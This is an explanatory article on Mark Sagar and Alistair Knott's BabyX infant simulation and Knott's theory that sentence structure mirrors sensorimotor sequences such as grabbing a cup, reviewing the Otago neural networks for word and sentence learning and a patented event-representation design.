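# Mark Sagar and Alistair Knott on embodied language learning in BabyX

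## BabyX and Knott's theory that sentences describe sensorimotor sequences

BabyX is a computer simulation of an 18-month-old infant. It has an animated face and body, a neural-network model of some of the processes in a brain of that age, and an interface through which a person plays the caregiver. A camera and microphone capture the caregiver's face and voice, and BabyX can learn words and handle objects in a simulated environment. Mark Sagar, who won two Academy Awards for technology that animates faces in films, started the project at the University of Auckland. By 2019, he headed both the university's Laboratory for Animate Technologies and Soul Machines, the spin-off company that developed BabyX further (University of Auckland, *Researcher recognised for developing the empathic side of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

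The linguist and cognitive scientist Alistair Knott taught computer science at the University of Otago from 1998 to 2022. With the modeller Martin Takac, he built neural networks that learn to put events into sentences. Beran (2015), in *Language and Sensory-Motor Experience*, reported on a computer "baby" at Otago that was learning English, Māori, Japanese and Slovak. That system was separate from BabyX, which has an animated infant and a live caregiver. The networks Knott described in those years had neither and trained on prepared pairs of events and sentences. Knott began contract work for Soul Machines in 2016, and BabyX's memory for events descends from an earlier model by Takac and Knott.

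Neither man works for Soul Machines any more. Knott's contract work ended in 2023, and he is now a professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, according to his staff page there. Sagar left in 2024 (Keall, *Founders out*, 2024), and the company went into receivership in February 2026 (Hunter, *Soul Machines in receivership*, 2026). Sagar has since co-founded FaiBLE Media, a Palo Alto company that applies AI to storytelling. AnimationXpress covered its launch in *Oscar winner Mark Sagar, Graphic India's Sharad Devarajan launch AI storytelling studio*.

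Sagar and Knott were drawn together by an interest in grounding, the connection of words to perception and action rather than to other words. A child who has seen, held and dropped cups can connect the word "cup" to those experiences, while a dictionary connects it only to words such as "vessel" and "drink". Infants get much of this grounding through joint attention, in which infant and caregiver attend to the same thing, often because one follows the other's gaze. The infant is then already looking at the cup when the caregiver names it. Discussions of grounding usually concern single words, but Knott's theory extends the idea to grammar.

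### Grabbing a cup

Knott set out the theory in a book, *Sensorimotor Cognition and Natural Language Syntax* (2012), and more briefly in *Syntactic Structures as Descriptions of Sensorimotor Processes* (2014), a paper in the journal *Biolinguistics*. His argument concentrates on one event, a man reaching for a cup and grasping it. Neuroscientists have studied reaching and grasping particularly closely, so there is a detailed account of what the brain does during the event to compare with the linguist's account of the sentence describing it.

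The framework comes from Dana Ballard and colleagues, who argued in 1997 that thinking, on the scale of a fraction of a second, takes the form of discrete acts of looking and moving. People shift their gaze about three times a second. Only the fovea, a small central patch of the retina, gives fine detail, so people see objects in detail one at a time. Ballard's group called a series of such acts a deictic routine. Linguists call words like "this" and "here" deictic because what they refer to depends on the speaker's situation. A motor command to grab is deictic in much the same sense, because it applies to whatever the person is attending to when the movement begins, rather than specifying an object such as a cup.

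Every step in a deictic routine starts in a situation that Knott calls a context. An operation takes place, the senses return a signal that it has happened, and the result is a new context in which the next operation can start. Knott counts three steps for someone watching the man and the cup.

The observer first attends to the man. Knott puts the agent first because of mirror neurons, cells in the premotor cortex of macaques that respond to a particular grasp whether the monkey performs it or watches someone else perform it. If people also use the same cells for their own actions and other people's, activity in those cells does not show who is acting. The brain has to establish that beforehand by entering a mode for executing actions or a mode for perceiving them. Knott treats this switch as an act of attention to the agent, who may be another person or oneself.

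Next the observer attends to the cup. Someone who reaches for an object looks at it very early in the movement, probably before settling on a detailed grasp, because the object's position and shape determine where the hand should go and how far it should open. In eye-tracking studies that Knott cites, people watching a reach also typically looked at the target well before the hand got there. The observer and agent therefore jointly attend to the cup while the action is still under way.

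Only then can the observer classify the action as a grab. The sight of the cup brings to mind several things a hand might do with it, and these compete until one is selected. The agent makes the selected movement, while an onlooker takes it as the best guess about the movement in progress. During this last step, the man is registered a second time, now as a characteristic pattern of motion. When the hand closes, the cup is also registered again, as something in the grip, which the agent feels and the onlooker simulates.

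The evidence for this order is uneven. The timing of eye movements supports putting the cup before the grasp. The case for putting the agent first rests more on inference from what a brain with mirror neurons would need to do. When people perform the action themselves, there is no glance at the agent for researchers to time.

### From the sequence to the sentence

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. Knott's syntactic model is an early version of Minimalism, the theory Noam Chomsky put forward in the 1990s. In Minimalism, every sentence has two levels of structure. Phonetic Form includes the order in which a speaker pronounces the words. Logical Form (LF) carries the meaning and is largely the same in all languages. Knott proposes that the LF of a sentence about a concrete event describes the deictic routine through which a person experiences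 that event.

The proposal becomes testable because Knott matches the parts of a phrase to parts of the sensorimotor routine. All phrases at LF have the same structure. The head gives the phrase its type, as a verb does for a verb phrase. The complement is the material that the head combines with first, and the specifier is a further position outside that pair. The LF of "the man grabs the cup" is a chain of phrases in which the complement of each phrase is the next phrase down. In Knott's reading, each phrase is one step of the routine. The phrase as a whole corresponds to the initial context, its head to the operation, its specifier to the returning sensory signal and its complement to the new context.

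The chain consists of three phrases. The subject agreement phrase is at the top, and its head holds the features by which a verb agrees with its subject (English has "he grabs" but "I grab"). The object agreement phrase is below it and does the same for the object, although English verbs do not show this agreement. The verb phrase is at the bottom.

| Phrase | Head (operation) | Specifier (sensory signal) | Complement (new context) |
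|---|---|---|---|
| Subject agreement phrase | attend to the man | the man, as an object in view | the object agreement phrase |
| Object agreement phrase | attend to the cup | the cup, as an object in view | the verb phrase |
| Verb phrase | grab | the man, as a moving body | the cup, in the hand |

The man and the cup each occur twice in the table, and in the same positions in Chomsky's LF. Chomsky's reasons were unrelated to perception or action. In Minimalism, the subject and object start inside the verb phrase, where they receive their thematic roles, the man as agent (the one who acts) and the cup as patient (the thing acted on). Both then move to the higher phrases to receive Case, the property that distinguishes "he" from "him". Minimalists stipulate that nouns need Case, and defend this by pointing to how much linguistic data the whole theory covers. Knott's reason is that an observer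 must attend to the grabber and the target before following the grab, so each participant has to appear once before the action and once during it. On this account, what linguists describe as movement reflects the brain's links between two representations of one thing, such as the cup seen and the cup held, rather than anything actually moving.

The verb also has more than one position in Minimalism, appearing at all three heads. People mostly talk about events after the fact, so Knott takes LF to describe a replay from working memory rather than the live experience. In working memory, the event is stored as a plan for repeating the three operations. Recordings from prefrontal cortex suggest that all the parts of such a plan stay active while the sequence runs. The verb and the information about who is acting are therefore available at every step, which would explain why the "-s" on "grabs"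 gives information about the man rather than the grabbing.

Knott argues that the match counts as evidence because linguists and neuroscientists reached the two structures from separate data by separate methods. That is a fair point, but Knott also had some choice about what to match. Matching three phrases to three steps depends on the agreement phrases in Chomsky's 1995 model. Several later theorists would do without these phrases, and in the original model agreement features had no meaning and disappeared before interpretation, whereas Knott needs them to describe acts of attention. His reading works well for the difference between "I" and "he", which corresponds to the difference between executing an action and watching one. It is less convincing for grammatical gender, which Knott leaves to further work.

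The count also omits phrases that most Minimalists accept. One of these, the tense phrase, sits above the subject agreement phrase, so if Knott is right, some operation must come before attention to the agent. Knott suggests that this operation is a switch between retrieving an event from memory and perceiving one, which would suit a phrase that separates past from present. There is evidence that the brain has two such modes. Experiments could test the prediction that people enter one of them at that point in the sequence.

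### Word order and other difficulties

Word order varies across languages, which needs explaining if everyone attends to the agent, then the target, then the action. Japanese follows that sequence ("man cup grab"), but English puts the verb in the middle and Māori puts it first.

Knott's answer comes from Minimalism, in which languages share the LF but differ in which of its positions they pronounce. The chain of phrases, read from top to bottom, gives "man, grabs, cup, grabs, man, grabs, cup". Speakers say each element only once, and children learn from the speech around them which copy to say. English speakers pronounce the subject high in the chain and the verb and object low, which gives "man grabs cup". Māori speakers pronounce the verb high and the subject and object low, which gives "grabs man cup".

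This answers the objection. But with so many copies available, the same chain can produce all six possible orders of subject, verb and object, so variation in word order can neither refute the theory nor support it.

Differences between languages that go beyond word order are harder for Knott's theory to explain. English has "John swam across the river" where French has the equivalent of "John crossed the river swimming", and no Minimalist would give these the same LF. Māori speakers commonly report simple actions in the passive. Knott replies that people can experience one event through several routines that leave them with roughly the same knowledge, and that each language has conventions about which routine to report. That seems plausible, but it means that a good part of any grammar is convention after all, and that knowing how people perceive an event is not enough to predict the sentence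 they use for it.

Knott's theory is close to Chomsky's, despite its emphasis on the body. Chomsky holds that babies are born with a universal grammar, an innate knowledge of what human languages have in common, and need only set a small number of parameters from what they hear. Knott keeps the parameters, as choices about which copy to pronounce. He also keeps the universal part, but attributes it mostly to the order in which people must look and act and to the way working memory stores that order. He supposes that this machinery was in place before language evolved. In his theory, the only equipment specific to language is a set of circuits that connect sensorimotor signals to speech.

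Knott also drops Chomsky's account of how a sentence is built. Minimalist derivations start at the bottom of the structure, which for Knott is the end of the event, but speakers begin talking before they have planned the end of the sentence. Minimalism also has trouble with partly fixed expressions such as "take someone to task", which children seem to learn as patterns of particular words. Knott instead relies on general-purpose learning, in neural networks that acquire words and sentences from examples.

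Some linguists doubted from the start that syntax could have a sensorimotor basis. In 2002, ten years before the book, James Hurford argued that thought before language probably contained nothing like a verb phrase, which groups the action with its object and leaves out the agent. In *Do sensorimotor processes have reflexes in sentence syntax*, Knott answered that the grouping makes sense if thought has an order in time, because the subject comes first and so stands apart from the rest. In "there is a cup on the table", "there" fills the subject position without naming anything. Knott takes it to stand for a bare act of attention, and the verb phrase to stand for the processing that depends on that act.

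When the book appeared, New Books Network introduced an interview with Knott by calling his claim "extremely atypical". Claims from brain science tend to imply that traditional linguistics is obsolete, but Knott's would make a strand of it more relevant than its defenders believed.

Another criticism, which Knott takes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, concerns verbs that have nothing to do with reaching. "Like", "frighten" and "own" take a subject and an object just as "grab" does, yet owning a cup involves no agent and no movement. Knott replies that the theory is about the order of mental operations, whatever those operations are, and that subjects and objects mark places in that order. "Frighten" is still awkward, because its object is the person who has the experience. Knott can handle it by supposing that the object is higher than the subject at LF, as some syntacticians have argued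 for other reasons, but concedes that this makes the theory of LF more complicated. The theory is strongest for the single event it started from, and Knott thinks it would be premature to give a detailed account of sentences such as "the company acquired a subsidiary".

Even for that event, researchers have been slow to test the theory directly. Reinboth (2020) points out in *Theoretical and Corpus-Based Investigation of the Relation Between Sensorimotor Processes and Linguistic Structure* that much of the follow-up work went into computer models of the memory mechanism. Reinboth's thesis, written in Vienna, aimed to supply human data. It used eye-tracking and motion capture to record where participants looked and how their hands moved in a task centred on describing actions, and it produced a new corpus and a tool for plotting gaze against hand speed. Some of the plots deal with glances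 at objects other than the target, which show that people's gaze is less orderly than the three-step sequence.

The thesis presents all this as a foundation for testing Knott's predictions, not as confirmation or refutation of them. It also describes the sequence more loosely than Knott does, as a default order in which the operations have to occur, or usually do. This difference matters because Knott derives the structure of LF from constraints on what an observer can do, such as the rule that nobody can attend to a target before attending to the agent. If people merely tend to look in that order, the structure of LF would need further explanation. Recordings like Reinboth's could help settle this, at least for the step from the cup to the grasp, where eye movements show the order.

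## Learning words from joint attention and sentences from sensorimotor sequences

If Knott's theory is right, a child who can follow an event already has the underlying structure of a sentence about it. The child still has to learn which words go with which concepts and when in the sequence to say them. Knott and his colleagues at Otago built a neural network for each of these tasks. Both networks ran outside BabyX and trained on simulated data, in which symbols stood for the things a child might see and hear.

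### Learning words from a speaker's gaze

The word-learning network implements a theory by the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello. In *The social-pragmatic theory of word learning*, he argues that children rely on general social skills to work out what a speaker intends to communicate. He offers this as an alternative to two other views. Some researchers explain early word learning as ordinary association, and others suppose that children have language-specific constraints that narrow down what a new word could mean.

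The two most important of these skills are joint attention and recognising that talking is a special kind of action, which affects what a hearer has in mind rather than moving anything in the world. Infants acquire both at around 9 to 12 months, when they also begin to learn words.

Experiments with older children support the theory. In *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions*, Tomasello and Akhtar (1995) had 27-month-olds hear a made-up word while an unfamiliar object was taking part in an unfamiliar action. Both were present when the adult spoke, so the children could not tell by simple association which one the word named. They worked it out from what had happened beforehand.

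Tomasello does not explain how an infant's brain represents a speaker's intentions, or how this helps the infant learn words. In *How infants learn word meanings and propositional attitudes*, Knott addresses both questions with a network that he and Gregory Caza published in 2012. It simulates an infant between about 10 and 18 months old and receives two streams of input, one of concepts for the people, things and actions that the infant perceives, and one of words spoken nearby.

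In Knott's five-step example, an infant sees daddy laughing, then a cookie, then a dog jumping, while hearing words such as "tv", "ball" and "toy", which match none of these. At the fourth step she sees mummy talking. She follows mummy's gaze and, at the fifth step, sees a cat running. Mummy has just said "cat" and "run", and both words are still active in the infant's short-term memory for speech.

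Across the whole stream, words match concepts slightly more often than they would by chance, because people tend to talk about what is around them. A learner could slowly pick up vocabulary from this alone, which is called cross-situational learning. But the match is much closer just after someone has spoken, so those are the best moments for learning words.

The network has to learn this itself. It has an experience mode, in which perception activates concepts and the network ignores words. Switching on verbal mode connects the active concepts to the words in memory. A separate part, the mode-control network, uses what the infant has just perceived to determine when to switch on verbal mode.

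Whenever verbal mode is on, the network predicts words from the active concepts and compares them with the words the infant heard. A good prediction produces a reward, and a bad one produces a smaller punishment. The mode-control network learns from these signals by trial and error.

At first, verbal mode comes on at random and the predictions are almost always wrong. Cross-situational learning still yields a few correct words. These words are more likely to earn a reward just after someone has talked, so the mode-control network starts to switch on verbal mode at those moments. The training data then become more reliable and the network learns words faster, which makes talking a better predictor of reward. Caza and Knott call this process pragmatic bootstrapping.

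They compared the network with a version that stayed in verbal mode all the time. The full network learned more slowly at first, because verbal mode was on only about half the time. Once it had learned to respond to talking, it sped up considerably, even though it was now learning only a small proportion of the time. The other version learned at a roughly constant rate. Caza (2009) had developed an earlier model of the same kind for a master's thesis at Otago, *The role of social-pragmatic cues in word learning*. That model reproduced features of the "vocabulary spurt" that many children show at around 18 months.

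The process takes a lot of training. In *Modeling Impairments in Lexical Development*, Vinos, Andrikopoulou and colleagues (2016) built their own version and ran 60 simulations. Their equivalent of the mode-control network took an average of 113,000 to 147,000 trials to reach full efficiency, depending on the settings. To start the bootstrapping, they had to set a low threshold for switching on word learning, so many events besides the mother's talking also triggered it. The vocabulary was so small that the simulated infants nearly learned all of it, which made it harder to compare how fast they learned nouns and verbs.

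Caza and Knott also make learning much easier for their network by giving it ready-made concepts and separate words, and by simulating an infant that can already follow a speaker's gaze. They built the closer match after talking into the data, based on evidence that speakers often look at what they are describing. The simulations show that a learner could discover this pattern without anyone pointing it out.

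They also suggest a change to Tomasello's theory that infants must understand what communication is for before they can properly learn words. The network has to learn a few words by association first, because until then talking does not predict a reward. Even after training, it has learned only that words are worth attending to when someone has just talked, and it has no representation of what the mother wants or why she is speaking.

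### Representing what someone says

Knott proposes that after training, the two modes become alternatives. In verbal mode, words then activate concepts without input from what the infant sees. When mummy says that the cat ran, the network first represents mummy talking and then, in verbal mode, the cat running.

This is one way to avoid a problem in representing one proposition inside another. "Mummy told the infant that a dog chased a cat" describes two events, each with its own agent and action. If a network activates all these concepts at once and labels them only by role, the labels don't show which agent goes with which action. Caza and Knott's network represents the events one after the other, and the change of mode marks the second event as what Mummy said.

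Knott argues that this is a simple form of what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a relation, such as saying or believing, between a person and a proposition. Someone can report that Jane believes a dog is chasing a cat without agreeing with her. Knott accounts for this by assuming that the network is committed only to what it represents in experience mode. The wording of such a report can also affect whether it is true. If the cat belongs to the Prime Minister but Jane does not know this, it is false that she believes a dog is chasing the Prime Minister's cat. In the network, the content of what someone says depends on learned links between words and concepts, so two descriptions of the same cat can activate different concepts.

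The network covers only talking, but Knott suggests that wanting and remembering could also have their own modes. Remembering would open a connection to long-term memory. It is less clear how the scheme would handle several layers, such as talking about wanting something. The word "want" would occur in verbal mode, and Knott leaves open whether it would also trigger the mode for wanting.

### Speaking by replaying an event

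Knott built the sentence network with Takac and Lubica Benuskova, who was also at Otago, and they published it in the journal *Cognition* in 2012. *Mapping sensorimotor sequences to word sequences* (Takac, Benuskova and Knott, 2011), a draft of that article, uses Knott's idea of replay from working memory to model speaking. Each step of the replay can produce words.

The Otago network receives concepts in order, and their positions show their roles. The participant that comes first is the agent. The network can therefore use one concept of a dog, and learn one word for it, whether the dog is chasing or being chased. Most other neural networks that generate sentences start from a static set of concepts with roles attached, and have to learn to put them in order.

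Eye-tracking evidence complicates this account. In 2000, Griffin and Bock found no systematic order in the eye movements of people who looked at pictures of events without having to describe them. People who did describe the pictures tended to look at each thing just before naming it, so their gaze followed the order of the sentence. Takac and colleagues reply that with a still picture, it is hard to tell whether someone is following an event or inspecting a scene. They report a clear order in an experiment with videos of reaching. They also suggest that the network could reproduce the eye movements people make while speaking if pronouncing a word triggered a glance at the thing it names.

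The replay of a man grabbing a cup produces "man, grabs, cup, grabs, man, grabs, cup", the seven-part chain that Knott finds in Logical Form. A word production network learns a word for each signal, including endings such as the plural. A control network then learns when to let a word be spoken.

To train the control network, the model replays the event alongside a sentence that the simulated infant has heard. In a verb-first language such as Māori, the sentence might be "grabs man cup". The replay starts with the man, but the first word is "grabs", so the control network learns to stay silent. The next signal, the grab, matches the word, so the control network learns to speak here, and the model moves on to the next word, "man". It passes over the cup and the second grab, finds the man at the fifth signal and reaches the cup at the seventh.

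The control network receives no information about the words or their meanings, only about the current position in the sequence. The rule it learns for "the man grabs the cup" therefore applies equally to any other agent, action and object. Takac, Benuskova and Knott (2011), in *A connectionist model of language acquisition and sentence generation*, the technical appendix to the article, give the patterns it learned for all six possible word orders:

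| Word order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | man | grabs | cup | grabs | man | grabs | cup |
| Subject–verb–object | man | grabs | cup | – | – | – | – |
| Subject–object–verb | man | – | cup | grabs | – | – | – |
| Verb–subject–object | – | grabs | – | – | man | – | cup |
| Verb–object–subject | – | grabs | cup | – | man | – | – |
| Object–subject–verb | – | – | cup | – | man | grabs | – |
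| Object–verb–subject | – | – | cup | grabs | man | – | – |

In the Minimalist account, English speakers pronounce the verb and object low in the chain, but the control network learned to say all three words at the first opportunity. Takac and colleagues attribute this to their training method and the narrow range of sentences. They expect that adding adverbs and negation, which come before the main verb in English, would bring the network closer to this account. The network still shows that children could learn word order by choosing which copies to pronounce.

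### Handling fixed phrases

Children also learn phrases such as "Winnie the Pooh", in which several words express one concept. The model handles these with a word sequencing network that learns which words tend to follow one another. The model averages this network's predictions with those of the word production network.

After saying a word, the model tries to predict another one from the same concept. It continues only if it is confident enough, which it measures using entropy:

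H = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀₆ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each of 106 options: the 105 words in the vocabulary and an end-of-sentence marker. The entropy H is 0 when one option is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. Another network learns how low H has to be before the model speaks.

Given the concept of Winnie the Pooh, the model can confidently predict "Winnie", then "the", then "Pooh". It cannot predict the word after that without another concept, so it goes back to replaying the event.

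The same method works for phrases with a gap in the middle. In "Daddy kisses me good bye", the words "kiss" and "good bye" express a single action, a farewell. After "kisses", the model cannot continue until the replay supplies the person Daddy is kissing, and then it produces "me". Because the sequencing network still has a trace of the farewell, the model can then produce "good" and "bye".

### Training and accuracy

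Takac and colleagues created an artificial language with English words and word order, and made five variants that differed only in word order. They took most of the 105 words from an inventory of words that toddlers aged 16 to 30 months commonly use. Every sentence had an agent, an action and an object. Verbs had more endings than in English, and the language left out "a" and "the" except in fixed phrases. Its grammar could produce 127,088 sentences, about a fifth of which contained a fixed phrase.

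The researchers trained ten simulated children, each with different starting weights and its own set of 4,000 sentences, about 3% of the language. Each child went through its set 30 times. They then tested each one on another 4,000 sentences it had not seen, counting a sentence as correct only if the words, their order and their endings were all right.

All ten simulated children learned the correct word order in each of the six languages. For the language with English word order, they produced 97.7% of the unseen sentences correctly. This figure is slightly inflated because Takac and colleagues took each child's score at the point in training when it did best on those same sentences. Accuracy was 98.1% for sentences without fixed phrases, 97.2% for those with fixed phrases such as "teddy bear" and 93.1% for those with fixed phrases that have a gap.

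Accuracy fell to 84.1% on a harder test that used verbs with objects that had never followed them in training, as in "Helen tickles banana" and "we hug pizza". The drop is probably a side effect of learning fixed phrases. The control network's rules apply to any words, but the sequencing network has learned that "banana" does not follow "tickles", which lowers the model's confidence.

The network receives labels for the agent, action and object in the order that Knott's theory predicts, so it never has to learn that order from perception. Its high accuracy therefore does not show that sentence structure comes from perception and action. A network that Franklin Chang published in 2002 can also use words in new positions, although it has no sensorimotor sequence and learns the order of roles such as agent and patient from examples. Takac and colleagues argue that their mechanism is simpler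 and handles fixed phrases better, but acknowledge that Chang's covers many more kinds of sentence.

Even together, the two Otago networks also do not fully explain learning from joint attention. The sentence network learns its vocabulary from scratch rather than taking it from Caza and Knott's word-learning network. Its training data pair every sentence with the right event, whereas finding the right pairings was the main problem in Caza and Knott's network.

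### Stages of development

The sentence network passes through stages that resemble those of children, producing first single words, then short combinations and then full sentences. Takac and colleagues compare these stages to children's development at 10 to 18 months, 16 to 30 months and after 24 months.

They built much of this progression into the training. The memory for heard sentences presents all the words at once at first, then gradually shifts to presenting them one at a time. The control network's output starts out entirely random and becomes fully reliable only after 15 passes. The model produces almost no correct sentences until the control network begins to take over.

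Some details within these stages are more informative because nobody programmed them in. Young children often use a new grammatical pattern with only a few words. After seven passes, one simulated child in the earlier draft regularly said "I draw" and "we help", but not "we draw" or "I help". In the later version, the most frequent verb combined with nouns about three times as often as an average verb after five or six passes. The ratio later fell to about 1.5 as the control network took over.

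The network also learned new words faster once it knew some grammar, as many researchers believe children do. In the draft, Takac and colleagues withheld the word "dog" and introduced it either early in training or after the network had learned its word order. The network needed an average of 8.7 further passes to predict the word reliably when it was introduced early, but only 2.6 when it was introduced late. Even 2.6 passes meant at least 40 examples, whereas children can sometimes learn a word from one.

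In other respects the match with children is weaker or unknown. Children often say "tooths" or "leafs" after learning the regular plural, but the network hardly ever made such errors. Its active vocabulary also shrank for a while early in training, as it became less ready to produce words. Takac and colleagues knew of no evidence that this happens in children, so it is a testable prediction.

The network's largest limit is the range of sentences it can produce, which excludes even "the man sleeps". Takac and colleagues planned to add other kinds, including sentences that contain other sentences. For these they would borrow from the word-learning network, treating "Mother says that Mary runs" as a replay of two events in a row. But for each new kind of sentence, Knott's theory requires independent evidence from psychology or neuroscience that people go through a matching sequence of operations.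 Takac and colleagues accept that if no such sequence is found, their hypothesis is false.

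## How BabyX turns what it sees and does into events it can describe

The Otago sentence network received an agent, an action and an object as ready-made labels in the right order. A simulated infant with a camera has to work these out while the event is happening, and some events, such as a cup breaking by itself, have no agent. Sagar, Knott and Takac designed an event model to do this, building on two models of memory that Takac and Knott published in 2016.

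### Remembering who did what

To remember an event, a network has to keep its participants distinct. If it represents a black dog chasing a white cat as "black, white, dog, cat, chase", the representation doesn't specify which animal is black or which is chasing. Takac and Knott addressed this with replay in *Working memory encoding of events and their participants* (2016). Their model describes individuals in a single set of units, one at a time. Separate fields for the agent and the patient hold pointers to these descriptions. Both pointers stay active, but during replay the model follows them one after the other, so the dog's colour doesn't mix with the cat's.

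Perceiving an individual also takes several steps. The observer selects a location, takes in either a single thing or a group there, and recognises what it is. Knott and Takac (2016), in *A simulationist model of episode representations in working memory*, matched these steps to the parts of a noun phrase such as "the cats". Selecting the location corresponds to "the" or "a", depending on whether the individual there is already in memory. Taking in one thing or a group corresponds to singular or plural, and recognition corresponds to the noun. This extends Knott's theory from sentences to the phrases inside them.

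Takac and Knott trained the working-memory model on a stream of simulated events. In some, one individual acted on another or caused it to change, and in others an individual acted alone. A map of 400 units learned which events were common, and another network learned to predict which were likely to come next, so that its predictions could guide perception. The companion model stored finished events in long-term memory and answered questions about them. Given "Mary" and "grab", it could retrieve the event in which Mary grabbed a cup.

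In *Roles for Event Representations in Sensorimotor Experience, Memory Formation, and Language Processing*, Knott and Takac (2021) again treated the perception of an event as a deictic routine. They still focused on transitive actions, in which someone does something to someone or something else.

The subject of a sentence can be the agent or the patient of the event. It is the agent in "Mary grabbed the cup" and the patient in "the cup was grabbed". A memory that records only these two roles does not determine which participant will be the subject.

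### Two records of each participant

Sagar, Knott and Takac (2022), in *Patent 3193435 Summary*, proposed recording each participant twice, once by its role in the event and once by when the observer attended to it. The document is the Canadian version of a patent application filed internationally in September 2021. The European version is titled *Event Representation in Embodied Agents* (2023). The application describes a design and contains no test results.

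In this design, the working-memory event representation has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| First object | the participant the observer attends to first |
| Second object | the participant the observer attends to next, if there is one |
| Causer/attender | the participant that causes a change or acts on something |
| Changer/attendee | the participant that changes or receives the action |
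| Action | the type of action, such as a grab or a smile |
| Go/become | a signal that something is changing |
| Cause flag | a signal that something is causing the change |
| Result state | the property or place in which the change ends, such as "red" or "to the park" |

The first and second objects make up the "stored sequence" area, and the causer and changer make up the "causation/change" area. Each field in the second area has a double name because it covers two roles that usually go together. Most actions on an object also change it, but Sue can touch a cup without changing it, and the wind can rustle leaves without attending to them. Sue and the wind both go in the causer field.

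Sagar and colleagues criticise earlier models for failing to represent changes of state and events in which one thing makes another change. That is too harsh on the 2016 model, since its training data included causative events. But the new design explains in much more detail how an observer could recognise such events.

### Watching a cup break

The observer uses two visual trackers, each following a region of the image. The changer tracker passes its region to a classifier that recognises objects and a detector for changes in their location or properties. The causer tracker passes its region to classifiers that detect signs that an object is acting on its surroundings.

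Suppose a cup breaks by itself. The observer attends to the most salient object in the scene, the cup, and both trackers start there. Evidence then builds up about whether the cup is a causer or a changer. The detector registers a change, and there is no sign that the cup is acting on anything else, so the observer records it as both the changer and the first object.

This decision puts the observer in a mode that lasts for the rest of the event. The causer tracker stops, while the changer tracker stays on the cup until the change is complete. The observer sets go/become and records "broken" as the result. The fields for the causer and the second object stay empty.

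If Sally breaks the cup, the observer will probably attend to her first, and both trackers start on her. The classifiers locate her head and hands, follow her gaze and extrapolate the path of her hands. These cues suggest a second object, so the observer records Sally as both the causer and the first object. The causer tracker stays on her, and the changer tracker moves to the cup.

The observer now recognises the cup and records it as the changer and the second object. Because each participant has a tracker, two more classifiers can work on both participants together. One identifies actions from the path and shape of Sally's hand (an open palm for a slap, a closed hand for a punch). The other tries to predict what happens to the cup from what Sally does. If the prediction fits, the observer sets the cause flag and go/become, follows the change to its end and records "broken".

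The change detector does the same job in both cases, because it always works on whatever the changer tracker is following. This lets the model account for what linguists call the causative alternation, in which the thing that breaks can be either the subject or the object of "broke". It also makes the two events easy to compare in memory. After seeing Sally break the cup, the agent can correctly answer the question "Did the cup break?"

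For passive sentences, the observer runs the action and cause classifiers on the changer alone. People can recognise a snatch from what happens to the object, without identifying who is snatching it. Sagar and colleagues suggest more tentatively that signs of an outside cause would distinguish "the cup was broken" from "the cup broke".

Following these rules gives the entries below for six simple sentences:

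| Sentence | First object | Second object | Causer | Changer | Action or change | Cause flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup broke | cup | – | – | cup | go/become | no | broken |
| Sally broke the cup | Sally | cup | Sally | cup | go/become | yes | broken |
| The cup was broken | cup | – | – | cup | go/become | yes | broken |
| Sally grabbed the cup | Sally | cup | Sally | cup | grab | no | – |
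| The cup was grabbed | cup | – | – | cup | grab | no | – |
| Sally smiled | Sally | – | – | Sally | smile | no | – |

The algorithm has a separate branch for making things. If Sally is attending to an empty spot, or to something whose type keeps changing, the observer concludes that she is creating an object, perhaps by drawing a square. To draw its own square, the agent first imagines one, and the imagined shape guides its movements. It learns to do this by making random marks and associating its movements with any shape it recognises in the marks. If someone gets stuck halfway through a drawing, the agent can use the same circuit to finish it.

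The agent can also attend to itself first, in which case it performs an event instead of watching one. Long-term memory supplies an event that would be desirable in the situation. The steps come in the same order as when the agent watches. Acting is better than watching for learning about causes, because the agent can vary its own movements and find out which ones are necessary for an effect.

### Subject, object and case

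In languages like English, the first object in the stored sequence becomes the subject and takes nominative case, as in "she", while the second becomes the grammatical object and takes accusative case, as in "her". The cup is therefore the subject of "the cup broke" and the object of "Sally broke the cup".

Ergative languages instead use absolutive case for the subject of an intransitive sentence and the object of a transitive one, and ergative case for the subject of a transitive sentence. The cup would be absolutive in both sentences, and Sally would be ergative. The causation/change area produces this grouping if changers are absolutive and causers are ergative. Sagar and colleagues group the participants correctly but swap the names of the two cases.

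Part of this success comes from how they define the fields. They count someone who smiles as a changer, on the grounds that smiling changes the body's configuration. If they counted the smiling person as a causer instead, the model would no longer match the standard ergative pattern. The model also has fields for both case systems and can accommodate languages that mix them, so it does not predict which system a language will have. Knott's account of word order has the same weakness.

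The link between attention and the grammatical subject is easier to test. The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that the participant with the most agent-like properties, such as movement and sentience, becomes the subject. These properties also attract attention, so Sagar and colleagues model the choice of subject as a competition for attention. Their model predicts that the participant an observer attends to first will be the subject.

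Knott originally claimed that an observer watching a man grab a cup had to attend to the man first to follow the action. In the new model, the observer can attend to the cup first, recognise the grab and never identify the man. This allows for the passive, but it weakens the argument that perception imposes a single order. It also raises the question of whether Māori speakers, who commonly report simple actions in the passive, look at the target first more often than English speakers do or replay events in a different order from the one in which they saw them.

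### BabyX and real infants

The agent in the patent application has a simulated body and brain like BabyX's, and both the agent and the user can move objects in a shared browser window. But Sagar and colleagues write only that the event model "could feature in embodied agents", so the application does not show how much of the model runs in BabyX.

Their papers about BabyX provide better evidence. The conference paper *A platform for embodied models of infant cognition* (Sagar, Moser and colleagues, 2021) presented BabyX as a platform for modelling infant cognition and used it in a model of event perception. The later journal paper, *A platform for holistic embodied models of infant cognition* (Sagar, Moser and colleagues, 2023), used BabyX in a model of event processing.

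The event model also provides the framework for BabyX's turn-taking. Sagar, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing turn-taking in caregiver-infant interactions*, argued that researchers who want AI systems to cooperate with people should first model how cooperation develops in infants. They focused on nonverbal behaviour and compared BabyX's interactions with users to those between infants and caregivers. The infants and caregivers also took turns without words, which is consistent with the model but fairly weak support for it, because different mechanisms could produce similar turn-taking.

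BabyX therefore runs at least a version of the event model, which it uses to process events and take turns. The patent application describes a design for handling passives and case but does not demonstrate it.

### Teaching BabyX words

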